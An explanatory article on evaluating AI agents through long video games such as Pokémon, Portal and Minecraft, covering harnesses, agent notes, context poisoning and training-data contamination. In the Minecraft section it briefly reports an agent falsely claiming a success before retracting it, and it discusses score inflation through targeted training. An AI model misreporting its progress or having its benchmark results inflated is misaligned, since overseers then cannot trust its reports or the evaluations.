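# Long video games as tests of AI agents, and the problem of training data contamination

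## How a video game becomes a test of an AI agent

Since 2025, AI companies and outside researchers have had AI models play long video games, most often the Pokémon role-playing games, to test how well the models act on their own over thousands of steps. The model plays as an *agent*, which means that it observes the game, chooses an action and sees the result, in a loop. A person has to explore, plan, remember things and recover from mistakes to finish such a game, but a model may finish one without showing the same abilities, because it may have learned much of the walkthrough before it starts to play. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, where players have documented the famous games in detail.

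### One turn of play

In a Pokémon game, the player moves a character around a map, catches creatures and uses them to fight other trainers' creatures. Eight of those trainers, called gym leaders, each give a badge to a player who beats them. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had finished one of these games, FireRed, using only screenshots. The company did not publish its setup, so Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan, built one and tried the opening part of the game. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) covers 2,000 turns, and the public log includes the model's reasoning.

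At turn 78, the model had just taken its first creature, Bulbasaur, from a table in a laboratory. It received one screenshot, the text of its own notes, and a fixed question about what it would do next. In its reasoning, it located the rival character just below its own and predicted that he was "about to pick Charmander before challenging me". It rewrote its notes to include a plan and waited for the scene to run. The next screenshot showed that the rival had Charmander, and the model continued from there.

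Most turns are routine button presses. The most common calls in the run were five presses of A to get through a conversation and five presses of "up" to walk along a corridor. An emulator, a program that imitates the game console, carries out the presses, and the model gets a new screenshot once the picture stops changing. Early in the run, the model tried to walk north and was blocked by a ledge. It moved along the ledge until it found a gap, then wrote in its notes that the player can go down ledges but not up them. Hu reports that the model never tried to walk up a ledge again.

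A *turn* is one observation followed by one decision, and it may contain several button presses (3.3 on average in this run). *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), a competition and benchmark for Pokémon agents, complains that different projects share no definition of "steps", "actions" and "turns". A reported step count therefore means little without the project's definition of a step.

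The *harness* is all the software in the loop apart from the model. It supplies observations, tools, memory and instructions, and carries out the model's actions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. Hu's harness is about 800 lines of code with two tools, one to press buttons and one to overwrite the notes. Others do far more. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the harness that an independent developer, Joel Zhang, built so that Gemini could play Pokémon Blue. It read facts directly from the game's memory, passed them on as text, and kept a map of every tile the agent had explored. It also offered one helper for finding paths and another for boulder puzzles, and every 25 turns a second copy of Gemini criticised the play. Gemini therefore had much less to work out from the screen than the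 model in Hu's harness, though both set-ups count as an AI playing Pokémon.

### Why the agent lives on notes

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic explains that, in its own interface, Claude can see earlier turns, instructions and tool descriptions only if the harness sends them again with each call. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness solely by this job, as an outside system that gives the model what it needs at each step and keeps out whatever would distract or mislead it.

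In a long game, the history soon grows too large to send to the model. Models read their input as tokens, which are fragments of words or pieces of an image, and the *context window* is the most tokens a model can take in at one call. A typical turn in Hu's run added roughly a thousand tokens. By the time the run stopped, a little past the first of the eight badges, its full history would have come to about two million tokens, too many even for a model with a million-token window. Hu roughly estimates that the whole game would take tens of thousands of turns.

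The harness replaces most of the agent's history with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. In Hu's set-up, the model writes a summary every 20 turns, and the harness then deletes everything the summary replaces, including pictures. The notes are kept outside that history and shown to the model at every turn. Zhang's harness for Gemini summarised every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. A harsher alternative is the context reset, which Anthropic describes as clearing the context window completely and starting a fresh agent with a written handover. Anthropic needed resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it tended to wrap up its work early as it neared the context limit. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were unnecessary.

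Evidence from 2025 suggests that a bigger context window only partly solves the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro could take in more than a million tokens, but once its context grew well beyond 100,000, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, an observation Google calls anecdotal. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of 25 classic text adventures in which the model keeps its entire history for up to 500 steps. Past 100,000 tokens, models wrongly treated objects as already picked up. In one game, most models climbed a cliff and could not get back down, although they only had to reverse the steps still in their context. Newer models do better. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and makes good use of its own notes.

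The content of the notes matters a great deal. Anthropic compared two of its models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, mostly recording what characters in the game had said, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar creatures, and it was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and kept 10 files in organized folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures. The notes don't account for the whole difference, since Opus 4.6 is also a stronger model in every other respect.

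A false note can be worse than none, because the agent rereads it every turn. In one of Hu's early runs, a small model wrote down that all movement directions failed. It then followed the note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Google's report calls this problem "context poisoning". Once an error gets into the agent's goals and summaries, the agent can pursue something impossible for a very long time.

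### What evaluators hope to learn

David Hershey, who built Anthropic's public stream of Claude playing Pokémon, told Engadget in *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* that he wanted to understand how Claude handles work over a very long period. This is the usual reason for testing agents on long video games. A *long-horizon* task requires a long chain of dependent actions, usually more than fits in the context window, and role-playing games contain many such tasks. For example, to teach a creature the move Flash in Pokémon Blue, Gemini had to catch ten kinds of creature, walk back to find an assistant who gives out the move, catch a creature able to learn it, and swap that creature into the team at a computer. A player new to the game also has to discover that the assistant exists.

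According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, interactive games require abilities that static puzzles do not, including exploration, planning, memory and the acquisition of goals. They also require an agent to recover from its mistakes. In one Pokémon run, Gemini lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses water creatures. It then spent more than 24 hours raising two creatures that do well against water, and won the rematch. Nobody had given it that subgoal. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, says the first difficulty is working out what the pixels mean. A low score from an agent that sees only screenshots may therefore reflect trouble interpreting the screen, in which case it doesn't measure the agent's planning.

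Games test many of the same abilities as office work would, but they are much easier to score. The designer has already divided the task into *milestones*, which are checkable events such as winning a badge or finishing a level, so an evaluator can give partial credit by counting them. Karten and colleagues use 15 milestones between the start of Pokémon Emerald and the defeat of the first gym leader. The TextQuests benchmark adds labelled checkpoints to adventures that can take a human player over 30 hours.

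Games also test reliability more severely than exams do, because a mistake in a game can make later steps harder, while a wrong answer on an exam doesn't affect the next question. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100 and can never repair a mistake will complete a chain of 500 dependent steps less than once in a hundred attempts (0.99 to the power 500 is about 0.007). Most mistakes in real games can be repaired, so success depends on whether the agent notices and repairs them. Karten and colleagues saw weaker models follow one small error in a Pokémon battle with a string of others and lose games they could still have won. They argue that coding and mathematics benchmarks don't reveal this failure because their questions are independent.

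Human players provide a baseline. An average player finished the Emerald stretch in 1 hour 22 minutes, and a top speedrunner finished it in 18 minutes. Evaluators can also measure *action efficiency*, meaning how few in-game actions an agent needs compared with people playing the game for the first time. This comparison is fair only if the game is also new to the agent.

### Four ways a game gets into a model

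*Contamination* is exposure during training to the test material, or to something similar, that raises an agent's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. With a game, this can happen in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

The most familiar is text. Guides, wikis and forum posts give a model *walkthrough knowledge*, which covers a particular game's maps, events and solutions. The plan that Fable 5 wrote at turn 78 is an example. It went well beyond the rival: the model would head north through Route 1 to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel at the shop, and bring it back. The model did not receive the parcel until turn 219. Hu was using a Chinese translation of the game, so the screen showed Chinese place names, while the notes used the standard English ones. A model that can translate might produce the English names from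 general knowledge, but it could not have learned about the parcel from the screen, which had not yet mentioned it.

Models can also learn about games from pictures and video in their training data. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a benchmark of newly built games, reports that a model shown screenshots from existing game benchmarks readily recognised the games and could describe their rules. Some of this may be sensible guessing, since a health bar suggests fighting in any game, but naming the game correctly from an unlabelled picture is harder to explain without earlier exposure. Video should teach a model more than stills, because a recorded playthrough shows the order of events and the result of each move, but a screenshot check cannot show which of the two a model learned from.

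A model may also have learned from records of play, or from playing the test game itself during training. For most of the history of game-playing AI, this was the standard method, and nobody would have called it contamination. From checkers in the 1950s through backgammon and Go to StarCraft II, researchers trained a system on one game and then measured how well it played that game. The two fastest entries in the Emerald race were also trained inside the game, using reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial and error with rewards. This is a problem only when someone treats the score as evidence about games the system has never played. Hu cannot say whether Fable 5 learned FireRed from the open internet or through deliberate optimisation, and has no evidence of the latter. Public runs also add to the contamination problem, because Hu's log and all 2,000 frames are now online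 for the next model to train on.

In *targeted training*, a developer trains a model on many games made to resemble those in a benchmark, but not on the test games themselves. This is harder to detect than a leak because a search of the training data for the test games finds nothing. The model's score may still overstate how well it would do on something truly unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper describing a benchmark of new interactive games, bases this warning on the project's earlier puzzle sets.

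An evaluator can change the map of a known game so that existing guides and recordings are no longer reliable. Building a new game and keeping it private also prevents developers from training an agent on the game itself. With either method, developers can still train the agent on similar games.

### Knowing the way is not walking it

When an ordinary question set is contaminated, a model that has seen the answer key can score by repeating the answers. A game can't be completed that way, because a model that can recite the route still has to line its character up with each door.

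*FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of browser adventure games, asked two models about particular game situations. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination, mixed with made-up details, on three of ten questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no contamination and played better. Ten questions are too few to measure anything reliably, but one GPT-4o case shows that a model can know the relevant part of a game and still fail to carry out the action in play.

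Karten and colleagues grant that the training data contain plenty about Pokémon, but they defend it as a test by arguing that turning this knowledge into thousands of good decisions differs from the recall that inflates scores on other tests. Their results give the argument some support, since models whose training data surely covered Pokémon made practically no progress in Pokémon Emerald without a harness.

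A model that already knows a game still has to press the right buttons, but it can skip much of the work of finding out what to do. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best example. In Pokémon Red, thirsty guards block the way into Saffron City. The player has to find out that a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city sells drinks, and that a guard who gets one will open the gates. Nothing about a closed gate suggests a vending machine, so a newcomer finds the link by exploring and trying things. GPT-5 could state the link before the game began. It would still have had to walk to the roof, but it would not have had to explore or decide what to look for, which are two of the abilities that long games are supposed to test.

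The TextQuests evaluation measures how much a known route helps by running each model twice, once with the game's official hints and once without. In the Emerald race, one team wrote its agent a guidebook with pictures of the buildings to look for, and that agent needed the fewest actions of the six that finished. The agent had other tools as well, so its result can't be attributed to the guidebook alone, but human speedrunners also study guides, which suggests that guides help.

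Walkthrough knowledge can hurt as well as help. In later remakes of the game, the same thirsty guards want a special item called Tea, which does not exist in the original. Gemini, playing the original, spent many hours looking for it. For the next run, Zhang told the model to disregard what it knew of the game and behave like a complete newcomer. According to Google's report, this seems to have prevented several such mix-ups but may also have deprived the model of some useful knowledge. Hu gave Fable 5 a similar instruction in capital letters. The model wrote down Oak's Parcel anyway, and much later recognised a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team. Such instructions change how a model plays, but evaluators cannot rely on them to make it play as if it had never seen the game.

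### Two rival explanations of a high score

If an agent finishes a famous game, the model may be able to explore, plan and recover from mistakes in an unfamiliar world. Before concluding this, researchers have to rule out two other explanations: the model relied on knowledge of the game from its training data, or the harness handled the difficult parts.

The harness explanation has strong support. Karten and colleagues say that the well-known runs of 2025 combined model and harness so closely that nobody could tell which was responsible for the results. Ashok and colleagues attribute earlier full playthroughs to harnesses that read the game's memory and simplified both vision and path-finding. Their further conclusion, that even frontier models cannot play through a game like Pokémon without such aids, is too strong, because they tested smaller, cheaper models and Fable 5 had already finished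 FireRed from screenshots.

For the strongest models, the harness explains less of the performance than it used to, so memory of the training data matters more as an explanation. Hu reduced the inputs to a picture and the model's own notes, and the walkthrough still appeared in the notes. Hu concludes that "a clean input channel is not a clean knowledge state". Changing the game but keeping a thick harness has the opposite weakness, because the engineer's path-finder works equally well on a new map. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator has to change only the game, then only the harness.

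## Playthroughs of whole commercial games

The game, the model and the harness have often all changed from one well-known playthrough to the next. The runs are therefore like medical case reports, which closely describe one patient without a comparison group. These playthroughs can show that an agent can finish a game under certain conditions, and they document in detail how agents fail over days and weeks of play.

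### Pokémon from Red to FireRed

In early 2025 David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Pokémon Red under the name Claude Plays Pokémon. Red and its near-twin Blue are the oldest games in the series, and to finish either one a player has to win eight badges, cross a cave called Victory Road and beat five strong trainers in a row. Claude came nowhere near finishing. It was still playing after more than a month, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continuously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* (2025), and Karten and colleagues count 35,000 actions for a small part of the game.

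The run ended up in a loop at Mt. Moon, an early cave. The agent went in, got stuck, used a burrowing creature to dig itself back to the start, and tried again. According to *Research Notes* (2025), it did this more than 100 times. An anonymous enthusiast posted that account on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI researchers, after running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red with nearly the same harness for each.

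In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in Joel Zhang's much more elaborate harness. Karten and colleagues report that this took 406 hours, while *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025), another LessWrong account, gives 813 hours and 106,505 reasoning steps for the original run. Zhang ran the game a second time with changed instructions, so the figures probably describe different playthroughs.

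OpenAI's GPT-5 then finished Red in 6,470 steps. GPT-5.1 finished the longer Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about three times as long as a person takes. Good harness design contributed to such results. According to *Insights*, the winning harnesses had a minimap that filled in as the model explored, and they instructed the model to explore nearly everything first. The model therefore always had a map it could read and depended less on its vision.

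Anthropic's models took a year longer than Gemini to beat Pokémon, with less help from their harness. The next four models that Hershey tried got stuck at the same point in the story as Claude 3.7, although they reached it faster. Claude Opus 4.5 got past it in late 2025. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), which Julian Bradshaw edited and posted for a friend, gives step counts for the rest of that run. The agent took 29,000 steps to reach an office tower called Silph Co., just over 50,000 to get through it, 8,000 for a wildlife park that had worried viewers more, and 112,000 for a mansion full of switches and barriers. Silph Co. and the mansion accounted for more than four fifths of those steps. The agent got stuck again in Victory Road, and Hershey restarted the game when Opus 4.6 came out two weeks later.

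Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. To cross the cave, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches, which the agent could not reliably find. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it finished the game in May 2026. Bradshaw's friend considers Opus 4.7 only modestly smarter than Opus 4.6 and attributes its success to better vision. Completion is therefore a coarse measure, because one missing ability can hold an agent at an obstacle for months, and a small improvement can then be enough for it to finish the game.

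Luck may have helped as well. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches a creature to dig. Earlier Claude models had used digging to escape from caves whenever they got stuck, which lost their progress on the puzzles inside. Viewers disagree about how much this mattered. One points out that Opus 4.7 took good notes on its solutions and could solve the same boulder puzzle several times, so digging would probably only have slowed it down.

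A month later, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots. Its published evidence is a time-lapse of under a minute, *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision* (2026). The caption states that the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra game-state information, but Anthropic doesn't report how many turns, hours or attempts the model needed, or what the run cost. Hu's independent repeat supports the claim as far as the first badge. Later Pokémon runs have combined different kinds of AI. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes one in which Claude Opus 5 coached another model when it got stuck.

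### Why the step counts do not compare

Even within the Claude stream, the amount of play in a step varied. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses in a single turn than earlier models, and it could press A several times at once to get through a conversation. One regular viewer suspects that it needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even though it took far fewer steps. The viewer concedes that an older model might have made more mistakes if given the same freedom.

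Hours are also a poor common unit, because they depend on how fast a company's servers respond and on whether the game waits for the model. GPT-5.1's run of Crystal was about 11 times shorter than Gemini's original run of Blue in steps, and about 7.5 times shorter in hours. Neither ratio measures how much better GPT-5.1 is, since the games and harnesses also differed.

Charts of steps per milestone also show progress as one rising line, even though the game lets players do many tasks in different orders. Opus 4.7 often left a cave half finished and did something elsewhere before coming back, which such a chart doesn't show.

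Some observers treat Claude's stream as the cleanest of the Pokémon tests. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026) gives the usual reason, that the other projects' harnesses helped their models much more. This is a fair argument for preferring the stream to the early Gemini run, but a weaker one for using it to compare Claude models with each other, because Hershey kept adding and removing parts of the harness. He removed a second copy of Claude that criticised the play, along with hints about the visuals and some general advice. For Opus 4.7 he added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for saving screenshots as a visual reference. Nobody has reported running the older Claude models through the whole game on the newer harness.

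As of December 2025, nobody had run the competing models through a full game on one harness, in large part because of the cost. The enthusiast behind *Research Notes* paid about $30 for every 2,000 steps in 2025, typically enough for a model to choose its first creature and reach the next town. At that price, 100,000 steps would cost $1,500. The developers of the three large streams each had free access to only one company's models.

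### How agents get stuck

Many early failures began with models misreading the screen. The first room of Pokémon Red contains a bed, a plant and a staircase. In the 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked straight to the bed or the plant, stated confidently that the stairs were there, then wandered around the room for 50 to 70 actions or more until they reached the real stairs more or less by accident. OpenAI's o3 usually did the same. The harness helped all three models read the screen by drawing red squares over tiles the character could not enter and cyan squares over those it could.

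Nobody has measured how often people get stuck in the same room. A reader of *So how well is Claude playing Pokemon*, another LessWrong post about the stream, objected to the claim that Claude played worse than a six-year-old, which rested on an assumption about how well six-year-olds play. The reader remembered being unable to leave the first room at eight or nine, because the way out is to stand on a carpet and press down.

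Some failures that look visual have causes other than poor vision. In Silph Co., Opus 4.5 needed a key card that was on the floor. The harness marked the spot with a small text label, but the agent usually missed it. When it did notice the object, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character. It had also concluded that items on the ground were worthless. It checked the same floors for weeks before one trip on which, for no apparent reason, it picked up the card.

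Opus 4.6's trouble with the floor switches is harder to diagnose. Bradshaw's friend writes that the model could not see them. A viewer who followed the run disagrees, and recalls the model describing the odd-looking tile and suggesting that it might be a switch. According to the viewer, Opus 4.6 mostly dismissed the tile as an item or decoration, and seldom thought to look for the switch before pushing the boulder. At one point it wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory. If the viewer is right, the model might have finished the game with better reasoning or better notes, even without better vision.

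Some misreadings led to context poisoning, which Google also reported in Gemini. In the laboratory where the player chooses a first creature, o3 recorded the balls containing the creatures two tiles too far to the left. For hundreds of actions it searched the wrong spot, talked to the other people in the room, and picked up the wrong creature, even though the screenshots showed where the balls were. Another time, it spent about 800 actions and $100 on a building it had mistaken for a Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures. o3's close attention to its own history was a strength, but it also made these errors harder to correct. Claude 3.7 retained less of its history and was better at discarding earlier claims.

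Claude had a stranger version of the problem when it had to board a ship. The gangplank runs down the screen, but Claude's instructions were to walk "up the gangplank", and it wrote in its notes that it should press up when it came near the ship.

Knowledge of walkthroughs did surprisingly little to correct such errors. All three models had learned in training that Professor Oak, who gives the player the first creature, appears in the grass north of the first town, but they often mistook an assistant in the laboratory for him and spent hundreds of actions on the assistant. A false statement in an agent's recent history influenced its actions more than what it had learned in training.

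Some of the longest delays came from circling a single obstacle. Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, outside the gym of a leader called Erika. To get in, the player has to cut down a small tree. The agent instead kept walking around the building, past the tree, testing the walls for an open path. It remembered that cutting had something to do with getting in, so it also tried to cut through the roof. Eventually it gave up and moved on to another part of the game. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once.

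The agent spent about 9,000 of the steps in between on a similar trap in a criminal gang's hideout. It knew that an elevator was to its right, but the only route there began with arrow tiles to its left. It stood on the same spot dozens of times and noticed the arrows on fewer than five of those visits. As the search went on, it began to mistake a plain grey wall for the elevator. *Insights* describes this as a general pattern in which the model relied less on the picture the closer it thought it was to its goal.

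Later models reduced all of these problems. Opus 4.5 recognised doors and important buildings on sight, and could usually repeat a task once it had written down how to do it. It also noticed sooner when it was repeating itself. Opus 4.7 misread fewer pictures, and after losing a close final battle it remembered to buy healing items for the next attempt. Fable 5 played without the coloured squares.

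Opus 4.7's readiness to give up on obstacles kept it from circling, but also led it to abandon puzzles it could have solved by staying. When it had trouble in a dark tunnel, it made a long detour to get a move that lights up caves, which it didn't need because the harness already marked the tiles it could walk on. The agent still had trouble telling when to persist and when to give up.

A single loss can also set back a much stronger model. In September 2026 the testing company Vals AI ran GPT-6 Astra for 141 hours in Minecraft, an open-ended game of digging, building and fighting. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (2026), the agent got further than any earlier system in that test. It then put its most valuable equipment in a chest, and an exploding monster destroyed the chest and the bed that marked the agent's return point.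 When the agent later discovered the loss, it spent several hours growing potatoes. Tom's Hardware calls this a very human lapse in motivation, but growing food is also a sensible way to start again in Minecraft, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which description fits better.

### Portal and Minecraft

GPT-6 Astra had already finished Portal that month. In that game, the player solves three-dimensional puzzles by opening pairs of linked holes in walls and floors, then walking or falling into one and out of the other. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze connected the model to the full game with a modified version of SourcePauseTool, a program that can freeze the game. The model received screenshots and its character's position, and sent back a sequence of inputs. The tool then unfroze the game, carried out the inputs, and froze it again.

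The run took 23 hours and 43 minutes, according to the times in Kocpc's account, but the edited recording without the pauses lasts about two hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* (2026) reports that the run used 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's public rates, though CozyBlaze paid for it with a $200 subscription. Because the game paused while the model planned, the model had no time limit on jumps that a person has to time by reflex. The run therefore tests spatial planning much more than speed.

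CozyBlaze told the model to complete the game, gave it no walkthrough or puzzle hints, and did not control the character. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model finishes Valve's Portal on its own* (2026) also reports no scripted help. A shortage of server capacity interrupted the session, which then continued in a faster mode of the model, so conditions changed during this single run. The accounts do not give the number of earlier attempts. As tbreak's *GPT-6 Astra completes Portal* (2026) points out, players have documented the game's rooms and solutions so thoroughly that finishing it does not show that the model could finish an unfamiliar game. CozyBlaze also says that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark.

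The most fully documented playthrough so far came from Google DeepMind in October 2026. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents did so in 27 hours and 14 minutes, dying 605 times on the way, or once every 2.7 minutes across the team. They could continue because a dead player in Minecraft returns to the world and can often recover lost items if someone reaches them in time.

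Each agent wrote short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a Minecraft character, and read the text that came back instead of looking at a screen. One program might make the character walk to a certain place and dig out all the iron nearby. The library finds paths automatically and reports every block around the character, including blocks behind solid rock that no human player could see. Faldor and colleagues added no strategy, route or game-specific tools, and the agents wrote all 2,783 programs themselves.

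To reach the dragon, the team needed twelve Eyes of Ender, which players make from materials found in two dangerous places. A thrown eye flies toward the nearest underground stronghold, where a portal leads to the dragon. One agent threw two eyes from different places, recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines crossed. Its estimate was 43 metres from the portal room, which was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village. Another agent later drowned while carrying all twelve eyes. That agent and a teammate each told another player where the eyes lay and when they would vanish, and the player picked them all up two and a half minutes before that time.

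The team spent nearly 14 hours in the dragon's realm. Ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and the agents did not act on this until about 21 hours into the run, nearly eight hours after they had opened the portal. Faldor and colleagues state that the model learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, and guides to the fight mention the crystals early on. The delay seems to reflect the same failure to apply knowledge from training that held back the much weaker models of 2025 in Professor Oak's laboratory.

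Teamwork did help with false reports. One agent's program reported a success that had not happened, and the agent retracted it two minutes later. Another agent reported that it was returning with precious materials one second after it had burned to death, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. In the early Pokémon runs, an error like that could go uncorrected for days.

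Faldor and colleagues describe the run as the first autonomous completion of Minecraft with only the standard library, no pre-scouted world and no game-specific tools written by people. These conditions distinguish it from two earlier projects they cite, which also killed the dragon. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played at a harder difficulty setting, but with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other used a fixed world chosen for speedruns, with hostile monsters turned off. As of early December 2026, neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November, appears to have a published completion of a whole commercial game. Other reports from the autumn cover only part of a game. For example, *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) describes the model clearing a single starting zone using raw server data.

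### What one finished game can establish

The table lists the main runs. A dash means that the accounts discussed above state no figure.

| Game | Model | Reported length | Reported cost | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Red | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 35,000 actions | – | no |
| Pokémon Blue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 406 hours, or 813 hours and 106,505 steps | – | yes |
| Pokémon Red | GPT-5 | 6,470 steps | – | yes |
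| Pokémon Crystal | GPT-5.1 | 9,454 steps, 108 hours | – | yes |
| Pokémon Red | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | yes |
| Pokémon FireRed | Claude Fable 5 | – | – | yes |
| Portal | GPT-6 Astra | 3,336 tool calls, 23 h 43 min | $571 | yes |
| Minecraft | four Gemini 4 Argon agents | about 24,000 model calls, 27 h 14 min | about $520 | yes |

Each "yes" is good evidence that the model can complete that game with that harness. The Minecraft result is especially well supported, because the game server logged the win and Faldor and colleagues recorded every program and message. The FireRed result has the least public detail, and without the harness an outsider cannot check what the model still had when "only using vision", such as notes or instructions.

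None of the runs has a reported success rate. Faldor and colleagues report that theirs was the first launch they tried, but at the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, since an agent that finishes one game in twenty would still succeed on its first try 5% of the time. For Portal and FireRed, the number of attempts is missing, so a reader cannot rule out even those low rates. A developer who made 20 attempts with an agent that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one win to publish.

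The runs can't be used to rank the models either. The two Minecraft tests don't show that Gemini 4 Argon plays better than GPT-6 Astra, even though Gemini finished the game and Astra ended up growing potatoes. Google's test used a team of four on the Easy setting, while Vals AI ran its test under its own conditions. Gemini has also finished Blue with much less help than it had in 2025. By the spring of 2026 it was using a harness comparable to Claude's, though it could still write its own path-finding programs. The year between the first Gemini and Claude wins therefore reflects a difference in harnesses as well as in models.

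All of these results depend partly on what the models remembered about the game from training. Gemini and Claude both routinely mentioned facts about Pokémon that they had not yet seen in play, including the rough locations of exits and important items. Bradshaw's friend believes that Gemini's first run got much further than Claude's largely because Gemini had memorised that a tree on the east side of one city hides the way out. In 2025 the enthusiast behind *Research Notes* had suggested instead that Gemini could perhaps see the tree and Claude could not. Nobody tested either explanation at the time, and a recording of the run cannot show which is right, because the agent would walk to the same tree in both cases.

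Bradshaw's friend also thinks that the models knew the plot but remembered little or nothing about how to solve individual puzzles. If so, the slow stretches in the mansion and in Victory Road are better evidence of the agents' own abilities than the quick progress between towns. This is an impression from watching the stream, but it fits the step counts, since Opus 4.5 spent most of its run inside two buildings where knowing the plot helped little.

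A reader of the same account asked whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon after all the publicity. Another replied that the company would have done so sooner, and that the model had improved as gradually as its predecessors had. The reply is plausible, but extra training on the game would also produce gradual improvement, so no one could settle the question without Anthropic's training records.

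Repeated runs on a fixed harness would solve the problems of reliability and ranking, but not the problem of memory. A full Pokémon game is too long and expensive to run repeatedly, as Bradshaw conceded when readers asked for older models to play on the newer harness. Karten and colleagues therefore ended their Emerald race at the first gym, so they could afford to run five models through that stretch more than once.

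## Benchmarks built from existing games

A benchmark turns a playthrough into an experiment that other people can repeat. Every agent starts from the same point in the game, with the same controls and the same kinds of information. The evaluator decides beforehand which events count as progress and how much time, money or play each agent may use, then runs each agent several times. In Pokémon, a shared interface would have helped show how much of Gemini's early lead over Claude came from its harness, and repeated runs would have shown how often each model would get as far as it did.

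These rules do not address contamination. Benchmark builders like published games because they are already long, varied and solvable, but models may know these games from training.

### The race to the first gym

The PokéAgent Challenge applies these rules to Pokémon. Karten and colleagues ran it as a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and then kept it open as a benchmark. One of its two tracks is a speedrun, in which the agent tries to finish the opening of Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible. The agent starts in Littleroot Town and has to pass 15 milestones, ending with the defeat of Roxanne, the first gym leader. The milestones form a single list, but the agent has to backtrack and choose between branching paths to reach them.

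The standard interface sends the agent the picture on the screen, along with the species, levels and health of its creatures. It leaves out the state of puzzles, moving obstacles, items and the moves each creature knows, so the agent has to work these out from the picture.

The ranking depends first on the share of milestones passed. Among agents that pass all 15, the fastest ranks first, and the number of actions breaks ties. Each milestone is worth one point no matter when the agent reaches it, so an agent that gets stuck just before Roxanne ranks below one that beats her slowly.

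The race covers a small part of the game. A streamer called adef finished all of Emerald in 3 hours and 13 minutes at a charity event in January 2026, according to Nintendo Life's *Awesome Games Done Quick 2026 Raises $2.44 Million for Charity* (2026). The speedrunner whom Karten and colleagues use as a baseline finished the race route in 18 minutes, roughly a tenth of that time. The race therefore ends long before late-game puzzles like those that delayed Claude for months in Pokémon Red.

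Karten and colleagues ran five models from late 2025 on a single harness they built. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while an average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also passed every milestone, but it cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models and its runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. GPT-5.2 fell between the Gemini and Claude models in time and cost.

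In the competition, 22 teams made valid entries and six beat Roxanne. The winner, Heatz, used a language model to prepare for the race and a much smaller neural network to run it. The language model divided the route into subgoals and, for each one, wrote a program to reach it and a short test of whether it had been reached. When a program failed, the model read a log of the attempt and revised the program or the subgoal. The network then learned to imitate the working programs and improved on them by trial and error. It found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary battles, moved through menus faster, and finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds.

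The runner-up, Hamburg PokéRunners, took 1 hour 14 minutes with a network trained entirely by trial and error. The team rewarded it for reaching new places, earning money and landing attacks, among other things. Every penalty they tried, including one for wasted steps, made its play so cautious that it stopped making progress. Both networks beat the average person, but they had practised on the game itself, so their times show how fast a system can become on a route it has rehearsed.

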